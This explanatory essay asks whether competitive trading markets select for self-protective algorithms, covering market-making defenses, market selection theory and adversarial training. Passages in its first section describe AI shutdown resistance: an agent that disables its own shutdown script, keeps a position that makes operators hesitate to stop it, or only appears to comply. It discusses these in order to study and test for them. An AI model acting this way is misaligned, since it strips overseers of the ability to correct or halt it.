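# Do adversarial markets select for self-protective behavior in automated agents?

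## What would it mean for a market to select for self-protection?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell stocks, currencies and other assets, setting the price, size and timing of each order. Rival firms run their programs on the same exchanges, and much of what one firm gains another loses. Firms whose programs lose too much close, while profitable firms grow and others imitate them. This process resembles natural selection, which raises the question of whether competition favors programs that protect themselves. AI safety researchers ask the same question about newer systems.

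What self-protection means depends on the threat. Any competently written trading program protects its owner's money from other traders, which is not usually a concern. It would be more worrying if programs protected their own operation from the people who want to switch them off. AI safety researchers call that shutdown resistance: behavior by an agent that prevents, delays or evades a stop by those entitled to order one.

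### One trade, step by step

For each security, an exchange keeps an order book, which is a list of the standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 2000) describes the two most common kinds of order. A limit order is a request to trade only at a given price or better, so it may wait in the book for a long time or never trade. A market order is a request to trade immediately at the best price available.

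Suppose a program places two limit orders in a stock's order book, a bid to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and an offer to sell 100 shares at $10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread. A trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell is called a market maker and earns money from the spread. A pension fund now sends a market order to sell 100 shares. The program buys them at $10.00 and now holds a position of 100 shares, which gains value if the price rises and loses value if it falls. A minute later, someone else buys those shares from the program at $10.02. The program's position is back to zero, and it has earned $2.

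Now let bad news arrive while the bid still stands at $10.00. The stock is suddenly worth $9.90, and the program has to cancel its bid before anyone sells to it. Latency is the delay between an event and the moment the program's response reaches the exchange. If a faster rival's sell order gets there first, the program pays $10.00 for shares worth $9.90 and loses $10, the earnings of five ordinary round trips. Traders call this adverse selection, because better-informed traders choose when to deal with the market maker. (The term has nothing to do with selection in Darwin's sense.)

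Real margins are about as thin as the example suggests. Fortune (2015) described the market-making firm Virtu Financial as earning its money through spreads. Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) reported about 3.2 million trades a day in early 2014, of which 49.6% made no profit, so a business like this depends on keeping its many losses small.

### The conditions for selection

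In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin noted that the resemblance may come from genes or culture, and that selection doesn't require a struggle over something scarce. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

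Trading programs easily meet the first condition. One firm's program cancels its bid after the price moves three cents, while another's waits for ten. Farmer addresses the second condition by comparing a trading strategy to a species, the capital behind it to the population, and the allocation of capital to selection. A strategy's capital grows when its owner reinvests profits or outside investors add money, and shrinks with losses. A firm that runs out of capital closes, and its programs stop running. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) builds on the same analogy, with wealth moving between strategies as old ones fail and new ones appear.

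Of the three conditions, copying fits markets most loosely. A firm copies a strategy in the strict sense when it runs the same code with more money or in more markets. A programmer who moves to a competitor usually takes the idea but not the files, and a rival who guesses a strategy from its trades gets a still rougher version. Each route preserves some resemblance, which is all that Lewontin's third condition requires.

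Competition without these conditions does not cause selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection pressures, in a note, from competitive pressures, which can exist even where nothing is able to adapt. If every firm rented the same program from one supplier, the firms could compete fiercely and the program would still not change.

Selection through capital is also slow. The industry considers a strategy good if its expected yearly return equals the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Farmer estimates that such a strategy needs about four years before its record is two standard deviations better than luck alone would predict. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything takes about ten years to grow tenfold.

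Programmers can change trading behavior much faster than selection through bankruptcy can. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates two mechanisms that the trading case combines. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's inherited behavior is fixed, and the population changes only as better-adapted individuals become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn, so adaptation doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. Farmer had already called financial innovation Lamarckian. A firm that loses money on stale prices on Monday can replace its old code with a tighter cancellation rule on Tuesday, without anyone going bankrupt.

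The failure of firms that lacked a protective feature may explain very little of why every trading program has it. Retuning also depends on what the firm measures. Lo and Zhao prove that when the evaluator scores the wrong target, a wider search only reaches the wrong behavior faster. If a firm ranked versions of a program by last month's profit, and that month had no accidents, it would see a safety stop only as a cost.

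### Firm, strategy or code

The unit of selection is the thing that survives or disappears. Philosophers of biology have found that the phrase covers several questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates two roles that matter here. A replicator is anything that gets copied. An interactor is anything that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A deer that outruns its predators is an interactor, and its genes are replicators.

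In trading, the firm is usually the interactor, because it holds the capital and can go bankrupt. Code is a replicator. A strategy, the rule that the code carries out, can pass from one program to another and spread across the industry even if the firm that invented it fails. A firm may also last for decades while replacing all of its code.

Switching off a trading program can even help a firm survive, at the program's expense. Virtu Financial told investors that when its risk system detected a strategy earning revenues outside preset limits, it would freeze that strategy and alert management. This wording covers unexpected gains as well as losses, and the company acknowledged that freezing strategies might reduce its returns in very volatile markets. It reported one losing day in 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014, and credited both this risk management and the diversity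 of its trading. This is the company's own account, in a document meant to sell shares, and it offers no comparison with a firm that lacked the freeze, so it can't show how much the freeze helped. The firm has lasted, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists $2,145 million of adjusted net trading income.

Selection at two levels can favor opposite traits. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outcompetes the normal one inside the cell, but fungi left with only the abnormal kind die. The same could happen inside a trading firm, where strategies compete for capital. A strategy that evaded the firm's risk limits might win a larger share, until the firm went under for tolerating such strategies. A claim about self-protection therefore needs to specify whether the code, the strategy or the firm is protected, because these are separate properties.

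### Four behaviors under one word

Even with the unit settled, the word covers four behaviors that have little to do with each other.

| Behavior | What sets it off | What it protects | The program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive logic (widening or withdrawing prices, defending a position) | Price moves, or losses to better-informed traders | The money at stake in the trades | Still running |
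| Self-halt | A preset condition, such as a loss limit | The firm's capital, including against the program's own errors | Stopped by its own code |
| Accepting an outside stop | An order from the operator or the exchange | Whatever the person giving the order has in mind | Stopped |
| Resisting an outside stop | The same order, or signs that it is coming | The program's continued running | Still running, against orders |

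Whether Virtu's freeze counts as a self-halt also depends on the level. The firm's trading system as a whole halts itself, but the risk system stops the single strategy from outside.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience in a way that makes the last two rows testable. An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that a human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the system has shut down. The "do" means that someone intervenes to issue the request, so the definition covers requests that would never come up in normal operation. They also define a weaker property, obedience "on distribution", which requires only that the agent shut down after requests that actually occur. A program whose operators never order a stop has this weaker property automatically, so even ten years without a failed shutdown would not be evidence that it is obedient in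 the stronger sense.

Suppose a stock falls 2% in a second and a bot cancels its bid and its offer, but keeps reading prices so that it can quote again when they settle. This is defensive logic. Although it has left the market, the bot is still running. No operator has asked it for anything, and a stop order would work as well as at any other time. If the bot had instead gone idle until a person restarted it, this would have been a self-halt.

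In another case, an operator presses the stop button and the bot keeps trading because the signal goes to a server that someone has unplugged. H = 0 and S ≠ 0, so the bot fails the obedience test just as a defiant bot would. Carey and Everitt's model distinguishes the two cases because it separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown event, partly to allow for agents that are unable to stop. Here the request never reached the code, and the bot would stop if someone repaired the link and pressed the button again. If its orders were unintended, it was a runaway algorithm, a program that keeps sending unintended orders until someone or something stops it. Carey and Everitt also quote a stricter standard from Nate Soares and colleagues, under which an agent should tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers. A bot with no code for checking the button falls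 short of that standard without opposing anyone.

The remaining case is an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model decides on and carries out a sequence of actions. The agent finds the script that would end its session and edits it so that it does nothing. The agent's own action now prevents the requested stop, and repairing the script won't help if the agent edits it again. This is shutdown resistance, whatever the reason for the edit. Another test is needed to tell whether the agent was responding to the stop, since it might have been clearing files that got in the way of its task. A tester can give the agent a script of the same name and size that has no power over it. If the agent edits both scripts, it was clearing files, but if it edits only the working one, it was responding to what the script does.

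This still leaves open why the agent would keep itself running. The usual argument is that it stays on as a means to an end, because it can't finish its task once it has shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent can instead come to treat its own continuation as an end. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent a task that its own shutdown would complete. If the agent still resists shutdown, its resistance isn't serving the task. Researchers have seen agents try to avoid shutdown in tests, though *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that this does not show a desire to stay alive.

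One loophole fits none of the four rows well. A system can avoid shutdown without disobeying anyone, by making shutdown harmful to its operator. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a separate requirement that shutting the agent down must never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. In trading, a program could exploit it by holding a large position that needs constant adjustment. Switching the program off would leave the firm exposed, so the operator hesitates. The pursuit of profit alone could produce such a program, even if nothing in its code refers to an off switch.

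### What would count as evidence

Finding a trait in the survivors does not show that the market selected for it. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) illustrates the difference with a toy that sifts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles happen to be red, only red ones get through. There is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* roundness, because roundness causes a marble to pass. Suppose, likewise, that every surviving trading firm has a kill switch, a control outside the trading logic that cancels a program's orders and blocks new ones. The switches may have saved those firms. But firms rich enough to build switches may have survived because they could also afford better engineers, or a regulator may have required switches of every firm.

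To separate the effect of one trait from the effects of traits that accompany it, Sober (2010) proposes in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* changing that trait while holding the others fixed. Nobody can do that to an industry, but events such as a rule that imposes a control on one exchange and not on a similar one can come close. A study would also have to rule out luck. Farmer notes that among 20 random strategies tested on four years of data, at least one will probably look significantly profitable.

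If a market selects for defensive logic, programs that cancel stale prices sooner should lose less to informed traders, other things equal, and should then attract capital or be copied. The evidence would count against selection if slower programs did just as well, or if every program had this logic from the start, since there would be no variation to select from.

Self-halting is harder to judge because a halt costs a little money on many ordinary days and saves money on a rare bad one, so it will tend to look like a handicap over a short record. If firms with halts outlived comparable firms without them over a period that included some accidents, that would be evidence for selection. Firms that removed their halts and prospered through the same accidents would be evidence against it.

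A program that has no means of interfering with an outside stop will accept one by default, so compliance by itself is no evidence that a market favored it. Stops do vary in how quickly and reliably they work. If firms with well-tested stops survive errors that ruin their rivals, the market is selecting for stoppable programs, though the selection acts on firms. Where a rule makes everyone install the same control, the control is explained by the rule rather than by selection.

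Selection for resistance would require the most. Some programs would have to interfere with attempts to stop them, do better because of it, and spread for that reason. A runaway bot that costs its owner a fortune before someone deletes the code meets none of these conditions. Variation is the first obstacle. Selection can make an existing variant more common, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of dark peppered moths under industrial conditions. Over many rounds, it can also build something new, like the beaks of Darwin's finches. Trading code with no access to its own stop control provides no resistant variant to start from, though an agent that can edit files on the machine it runs on might provide one.

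The strongest evidence against selection for self-protection would be that operators find resistant versions and remove them before they spread. But operators can remove only the versions they find. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages under human control and shows that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favor evading the rules or only appearing to comply. The absence of known resistance in a market is therefore good evidence only to the extent that people there were testing whether they could stop their agents.

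## How do trading algorithms protect themselves from other traders?

The market maker that paid $10.00 for shares worth $9.90 lost to someone with better or faster information. Trading programs have several defenses against such losses. Some are in the program's own code, while others run on the exchange's computers, so they still work when the program is too slow or has lost its connection.

### Charging for the risk

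A market maker usually can't tell whether the next trader knows something it doesn't. It can still set its buying price (the bid) and its selling price (the ask) so that its gains from uninformed traders cover its losses to informed ones. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out how far apart those prices have to be. In their model, traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy one unit at the ask, sell one at the bid, or leave. The market maker has no running costs and breaks even on average, because a rival would undercut any ask that gave it an expected profit.

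Suppose an asset is worth either 99 or 101 with equal chance, so its expected value is 100. Informed traders know which it is and make up 20% of arrivals. The other 80% trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the price. Out of 100 arrivals, the market maker should expect 50 buyers on average. Forty of them are uninformed, and ten are informed, since informed traders buy only if the value is 101. If the ask is A, the market maker gains A − 100 on average from each uninformed buyer and loses 101 − A to each informed one. It breaks even when

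40 × (A − 100) = 10 × (101 − A),

which gives A = 100.20. The market maker gains 0.20 on each of 40 sales and loses 0.80 on each of 10, so the two sides cancel at 8. The same calculation for sellers gives a bid of 99.80.

If 60% of traders are informed, 20 of the 50 expected buyers are uninformed and 30 are informed. The equation becomes 20 × (A − 100) = 30 × (101 − A), so the ask rises to 100.60 and the bid falls to 99.40. The spread triples from 0.40 to 1.20, although the asset is no riskier than before.

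The quotes also move after each trade. With 20% informed traders, one purchase raises the probability that the asset is worth 101 from 50% to 60%. The expected value rises to 100.20, the price the market maker just received, so on average it breaks even on the sale. Its next quotes are 100.00 and about 100.38. If informed traders keep buying, the market maker continues to quote, but its ask climbs toward 101 and their advantage shrinks.

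This defense protects the market maker's average profit but not any single trade, since each informed buyer still costs it 0.80 at the first ask. It relies on uninformed traders to cover these losses, and they may not be willing to. Glosten and Milgrom also studied a version in which uninformed traders drop out as prices get worse. In one of their examples, an informed share of 30% is enough that the market maker can't break even at any ask, because every increase drives away more of the customers who were covering its losses. It then has to set a price so high that nobody buys, which amounts to withdrawing. The withdrawal can sustain itself, because without trades, prices don't absorb new information and the informed traders keep their advantage. In a crash, many market makers may withdraw at the same time.

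### Racing to cancel

A market maker can also lose money on news that everyone has. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which process orders one at a time. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, every fast trader can see that the quotes on funds tracking the same index are out of date. The market maker sends a cancellation while other firms send orders to trade at the old price. Even if they are all equally fast, the exchange has to process one message first. If another firm's order is processed before the cancellation, that firm trades at the outdated price, which traders call "sniping" or "picking off" the quote.

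Suppose five firms are equally fast, one of them is the market maker, and its outdated quote is worth £10 to whoever trades against it. The market maker's cancellation arrives first one time in five, so its expected loss is £8. Each of the other four firms, the snipers, expects to gain £2. Market making pays as well as sniping only if the spread brings in £10 per race from ordinary customers, which leaves £2 after the expected loss.

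In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) extend the model to derive that a slow market maker loses £10 in every race but takes in £10 at the same spread, so it breaks even. A program can therefore do without fast cancellation if its spread is wide enough. A fast market maker still does better, earning £2 in the example where a slow one earns nothing. But if all five firms double their speed, each still wins one race in five.

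A firm may trade against an outdated quote without looking for one. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Adopt a Quote Protection Timer* (2023), a notice of a proposal by the options exchange Cboe, illustrates this with three market makers. The first is willing to buy an option at 10.00, and the other two offer to sell it at 10.20 and 10.15. The underlying stock rises, and all three systems send new quotes, but the first system receives the news three microseconds (millionths of a second) before the others. Its new bid of 10.20 reaches the exchange while both old offers are still there, and it buys from both rivals. The first system was probably only trying to update its own prices, but this defensive update caused losses for its rivals.

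Ordinary market data can't show how often such races happen, because a failed attempt to trade or cancel leaves the order book unchanged. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message record, which includes failed attempts. It contained about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price in the same stock, at least one succeeded, at least one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cutoff depended on the exchange's processing time and was typically around 180 microseconds.

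They found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, in the average stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the stock's trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and all races together were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. They extrapolated this to around $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. They estimated that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

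In these data, cancellations won only about 10% of races, while attempts to trade won about 90%. These figures don't measure how often cancelling works in general, because they leave out successful cancellations made so early that nobody contested the quote. Many market makers also seem not to have raced at all. In the first 500 microseconds, the average race drew about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 cancellations, which fits the theory that slower firms accept sniping and charge for it.

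The fastest firms used their speed more for attack than for defense. In races, the top six accounted for about 80% of the volume traded against standing quotes but supplied only 42% of the quotes that traded. In *Fools Rush In* (2020), Hanifan and Cartlidge simulated the computing time of several well-known trading algorithms and found that speed affected profits, but the faster algorithm did not always win.

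Cancelling a quote is a retreat, since the program withdraws its offer and can quote again a moment later. Exchanges could change their rules to make this easier. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders and executing them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that arriving ten microseconds late would rarely matter. Cboe's narrower proposal would have made certain orders from other market makers wait up to five milliseconds before trading against a market maker's standing quote, far longer than the three microseconds that decided its example.

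### Limiting the position

A market maker that buys more than it sells accumulates shares, and a fall in the price can then wipe out many days of spread income. To reduce its position, it can lower both its bid and its ask, which makes other traders less likely to sell to it and more likely to buy from it. Stopping quoting altogether is more drastic and would leave it holding the shares.

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a rule for doing this. The program first calculates a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to a trader that already holds a certain number of them:

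r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best ask, and q is the number of shares the program holds. The firm chooses γ to reflect how much it dislikes risk. The price's volatility is σ, and T − t is the time left until the firm values the position. The program places its bid and ask on either side of r instead of s.

If the mid-price is 100, γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and one unit of time remains, each share held lowers the reservation price by 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.40. A program with two shares therefore has a reservation price of 99.20. A second formula gives a spread of about 1.69 with the parameters from the paper's simulations. The program therefore bids 98.35 and asks 100.05, instead of the 99.15 and 100.85 it would quote with no position. The model assumes that trades become exponentially rarer as a quote moves away from the mid-price, so at these quotes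 the program sells about eleven times as often as it buys, and its position soon shrinks.

In 1,000 simulated runs, Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule with a program that had the same average spread but always centered its quotes on the mid-price. The rule earned slightly less, 65.0 against 68.4, but the standard deviation of its profit was 6.6, compared with 12.7. When they raised γ tenfold, the rule gave up much more profit, earning 31.4 against 44.0 for the comparison program.

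The simulated price moves at random and no trader can predict it, so these numbers measure protection against bad luck, not against informed traders. The same rule should also help against informed traders, because the program lowers its bid by 0.40 after each share it buys. Developers can also train a program to learn this kind of caution. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained a market maker against an adversary that controls volatility and order flow, and subtracted a penalty for large positions from the market maker's reward.

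Inventory control differs from the other defenses because reducing risk may require more trading. In the example, a program holding five shares has a reservation price of 98.00 and an ask of about 98.85. The ask is below the mid-price, so the program is offering to sell at a loss to reduce its inventory. If the operator stops the program before the shares are sold, somebody else has to sell them, and that exposure can make an operator hesitate to shut it down.

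### Discounting misleading orders

The defenses described so far rely on the orders in the book being genuine. Spoofers mislead other traders by placing orders they intend to cancel before execution. US commodities law prohibits spoofing.

Many trading programs are vulnerable because they use the volume in the order book to predict the next price. In an example from Hanifan and Cartlidge, the best bid is £0.97 for one unit and the best ask is £0.99 for two units, so the midpoint is £0.98. The microprice, a more sensitive estimate, weights the bid price by the volume at the ask and the ask price by the volume at the bid. This gives (0.97 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) / 3, or about £0.977, which is below the midpoint because there is more to sell than to buy.

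Now suppose a spoofer adds nine units to the bid at £0.97. The microprice rises to about £0.987, although nobody has traded. A program that relies on it might raise its own bid to £0.98. The spoofer sells to the program at that price, a penny more per unit than the original bid, and then cancels the nine units.

A programmer can limit the damage by capping how much volume counts at any one price. With a cap of three units, the same nine false units raise the microprice only to £0.982, about half as far. The program could also ignore orders until they have stood for a while, or give more weight to completed trades, which are costly to fake. The program can also stop quoting for a few seconds if the volume in the book swings implausibly fast.

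These defenses protect the program's estimate of the price by limiting how much it reacts to orders. The program doesn't need to identify the spoofer or act against it. But a cap on volume also discounts genuine large orders. If a pension fund really wants nine units, a program with the cap will raise its prices too little and sell to the fund too cheaply. Treating every cancelled order as suspicious wouldn't work well either, because honest market makers routinely cancel orders to avoid sniping. The legal difference between them and spoofers is intent, which another program can't observe. Firms have good reason to keep their filters secret, since a spoofer who knew the cap or the waiting time could work around it.

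### Letting the exchange pull the quotes

Options market makers also risk losing money on many quotes at once. One stock may have hundreds of options with different exercise prices and expiry dates, and a market maker may be quoting on all of them. When the stock price moves, all those quotes go out of date together, and rivals can trade against dozens of them before the first cancellation arrives. Each trade might be small enough to pass any check on a single order even though the combined loss is ruinous.

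Some exchanges therefore cancel a market maker's quotes if it makes too many trades in a short time. CME Group's *Mass Quote Protections* describes how this works for options on futures at CME, a large US derivatives exchange. The first trade against a market maker's quote starts a one-second window, during which the exchange adds up the contracts traded. If the total reaches a preset threshold, the exchange cancels all of the market maker's quotes in that group of options and rejects new ones until the firm sends a reset instruction.

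Besides counting contracts, the exchange can track the fraction of each quote that has traded. If other traders take 100 units of a 150-unit bid and then 40 units of a 100-unit offer, the fractions are 66.67% and 40%, which together exceed a threshold of 100%. The exchange can also track net exposure to the underlying price, so that purchases and sales of the same option offset each other and only a lopsided run of trades triggers the cancellation.

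The protection has gaps. The exchange checks the total only after each trade, so if the threshold is 100 contracts and the count is 99, a trade for all ten contracts in a quote takes the count to 109 before the protection triggers. The count also returns to zero after each window, so a rival could take 900 contracts in every window without triggering a threshold of 1,000. The protection covers quotes but not ordinary orders, which the program can keep sending. A firm resets the protection by sending a message, which its software could do automatically.

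At CME, the threshold is controlled by the clearing firm, the company that must meet the trader's obligations if the trader can't pay. CME Group's *User Help System* describes the tool as a way for clearing firms to manage over-exposure, so it protects the clearing firm's money as well as the market maker's. CME Group also requires every firm that uses these quotes to have at least one such limit for each group of options, so they all have one because of the rule, not because of selection.

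A large market maker may trade through several connections, and a limit on one does not protect its quotes on the others. CME Group's *Mass Quote Protection Session Linking* (2026) describes an extension, scheduled for July 2026, that lets a firm link up to five connections. When a burst of trades pushes one connection to its limit, the exchange cancels the quotes on all the linked connections, including those that have not reached their own limits. Each connection must then send its own reset before it can quote again.

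Market makers can't withdraw indefinitely. According to the exchange's filing, Cboe's market makers must provide continuous electronic quotes in return for their special status. Tools like CME's let a firm reset and return within moments, which fits such a duty better than a long absence would. With these tools, the firm also doesn't have to quote very wide prices all day to protect itself against the rare second when all its quotes trade at once.

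### Cancelling when the connection fails

None of a trading program's own defenses work if it can't reach the exchange. If its cable fails, it may still calculate the right response to bad news, but its cancellation never arrives, so its outdated bid stays in the order book.

With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange monitors a firm's connection and cancels its standing orders or quotes when the connection drops, so the firm avoids new trades at prices it can no longer change. CME Group's *Market Makers* lists logging out, losing the connection and excessive trading as events that can trigger its protections for quotes. Cancellation leaves the firm's existing position in place, and the firm may have to use another connection or a telephone to reduce it.

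If a false alarm cancels a firm's orders, they lose their place in the queue, because at most exchanges orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. Even after a half-second connection drop, the program has to place its orders again at the back. A firm with good positions in many queues might prefer to leave its orders standing through short interruptions and accept the risk.

Cancel-on-disconnect treats a lost connection as a sign that the firm's program is gone, and it protects the firm's money without any action by the program. It doesn't help when the program is still connected but wrong, such as when a bot stuck in a loop sends the same mistaken order again and again.

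## Does competition remove unprotected strategies?

Many trading programs defend against other traders, perhaps because programs without defenses lost their money and disappeared. Economists call the general idea market selection and have argued since the 1950s about what it favors.

### Profit, luck and survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that a firm facing an uncertain future can't choose the action with the highest profit, because each action has a range of possible outcomes. Firms survive if they actually make money and disappear if they lose it, whatever their reasoning was. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving, and an observer might think they had planned their route.

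In this account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. If no firm in a market protects itself, the market can't select for protection. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. We therefore learn little from a trading firm's long life unless we know how many firms started and how much each risked.

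In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximize profit, as quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). But that paper also describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which the policy that maximizes expected profit is different from the one that maximizes the chance of survival. In the model, a firm's profits are random and its owners decide how much to withdraw. Owners who want the highest expected dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, and a long enough run of losses can use up any fixed amount. For a trading firm, cash reserves are a form of protection, and owners may prefer to pay them out.

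### A good bet that ruins the bettor

Even a trader who is right about the odds can go broke by betting too much. Suppose a trader can bet again and again at even odds on something that has a 60% chance of happening. If the trader stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 60% of the bets win, so the typical growth factor per round is

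(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4.

| Share of wealth staked | Change in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | $749 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | $3.34 |

The larger stake has a higher average payoff because a few very lucky bettors become rich. After 100 rounds, someone who stakes half has an expected wealth of about $1.4 million, but only 24% of these bettors have more than the $100 they started with. Staking 20% gives the fastest long-run growth for this bet. That stake comes from the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

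Selection by wealth would therefore favor the smaller stake, but it takes time. If two traders bet on the same events, one staking half of their wealth each round and the other 20%, the trader with the larger stake is ahead in 38% of cases after ten rounds and in 6% after 100.

### Which traders end up with the money

In a real market, prices depend on what everyone else is buying, so the odds aren't fixed. Blume and Easley's 1992 model accounts for this. Each security pays out if a particular event happens, and each trader follows a rule for how much wealth to save and how to divide the savings among the securities. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, a trader who divides their savings in proportion to the true probabilities eventually owns everything.

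In the betting example, this trader would put 60% of their wealth on a win and 40% on a loss. At even odds, each dollar on the correct outcome returns two, so the trader's wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after a win or 0.8 after a loss, the same as if they had staked 20% on a win. The rule that ends up with all the market's wealth is therefore equivalent to the Kelly rule.

The result depends on somebody using that rule. If nobody does, the traders with the most accurate predictions don't necessarily prosper, as Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* Suppose traders can repeatedly make an even-money bet that has a 60% chance of winning. One trader wrongly thinks the chance is 55% and follows the Kelly rule, staking 10% of their wealth each round. Their wealth grows by about 1.5% a round. Another trader knows the chance is 60% but stakes half their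 wealth each round, and goes broke.

In Sandroni's model, traders choose how much to save according to their preferences. If all traders are equally patient and some have accurate expectations, only those with accurate expectations survive. Blume and Easley later extended this result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event. A trader who thinks a crash is impossible will sell every claim that pays out in a crash, and will have nothing if one occurs. A trader who estimates the probability of a crash correctly can survive, whether cautious or bold. In these models, competition removes traders who misjudge the risk of disaster, but it doesn't favor caution as such.

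Real markets are incomplete. For instance, no exchange lists a security that pays out when a particular firm's software gets stuck in a loop. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs can be the ones who vanish. If optimists push up the price of an asset, the accurate traders may sensibly save less, which shrinks their share of the wealth.

A strategy's success also depends on which other strategies are in the market. In *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004) simulated competition between investment rules using actual dividends from companies in the Dow Jones index. Some rules that looked rational did very badly against rules that looked irrational. The economists' own rule, derived from evolutionary theory, eventually took all the wealth from several standard rivals. The simulation selected rules by wealth, but only from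 a set that people had written beforehand.

### Strategies that usually look safe

These results mostly concern the long run, and a dangerous strategy can look profitable for years. A program that normally earns $1 a day but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $5,000 loses about $4 a day on average. Yet it has a 78% chance (0.999^250) of getting through a 250-day trading year without the big loss. A firm selling options that pay out only in a crash has roughly this pattern of profits.

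If 1,000 firms ran such programs independently, about 779 would still have no losses after one year, 368 after four years and 82 after ten. Farmer estimates that it takes about four years to distinguish a good strategy from luck. Waiting that long wouldn't help here, because a record of exactly $1 every day contains no sign of the risk. A safe program that earns a steady 50 cents a day would look half as good as most of its dangerous competitors.

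Competition eventually destroys these firms, but the strategy can outlast them. About 22% of its users suffer the big loss each year. If three newcomers copy the strategy for every ten users that have not yet suffered the loss, the strategy remains about as common as before.

Bonuses give individual traders a reason to use such a strategy. Suppose the trader who runs the program receives 10% of each year's profit and owes nothing after a loss. The trader gets $25 for a year without a loss, so the expected bonus is about $19 a year, while the firm loses about $1,000 a year on average.

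The owners may also be content, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested. Say they put in $500 and withdraw each day's dollar. On average they collect $999 before the disaster, which costs them their $500. Lenders, trading partners or the clearing firm bear the remaining $4,500. Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, makes this more attractive. If the owners borrow enough to double every position, they collect $2 a day and the disaster costs $10,000, but they still lose only $500.

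In this example, selection by profit works as Friedman described, except that the owners keep the profit while others bear most of the loss. A lender or clearing firm that had worked out the risk would demand more capital or refuse the business. This would remove the strategy much sooner than bankruptcies would, but by deliberate decision rather than by selection.

### Training against an opponent

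These processes are hard to observe in real markets, where firms keep their code secret and many things change at once. Researchers can control what the programs experience in simulations, though many simulation studies are about learning rather than selection.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a hostile opponent could make a program cautious without anyone telling it to be. They took the market-making model of Avellaneda and Stoikov and added an adversary, a second learning program that controls the trend in the price, how often customers arrive, and how quickly trading falls off as the quotes move away from the mid-price. The adversary gains whatever the market maker loses, and it can see the market maker's position. The two programs learned by trial and error over a million simulated sessions.

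For comparison, Spooner and Savani trained other market makers in a market with fixed conditions and in one where conditions changed at random between sessions. They then tested all the programs in the fixed market. Only the program in the last row of this table received a penalty for holding a position.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Standard deviation of final position |
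|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.55 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.14 |
| Adversary controls everything | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.94 |
| Adversary controls only customer arrivals | 66.9 | 13.1 | 7.76 |
| Fixed conditions, with a penalty for positions | 63.4 | 6.8 | 1.45 |

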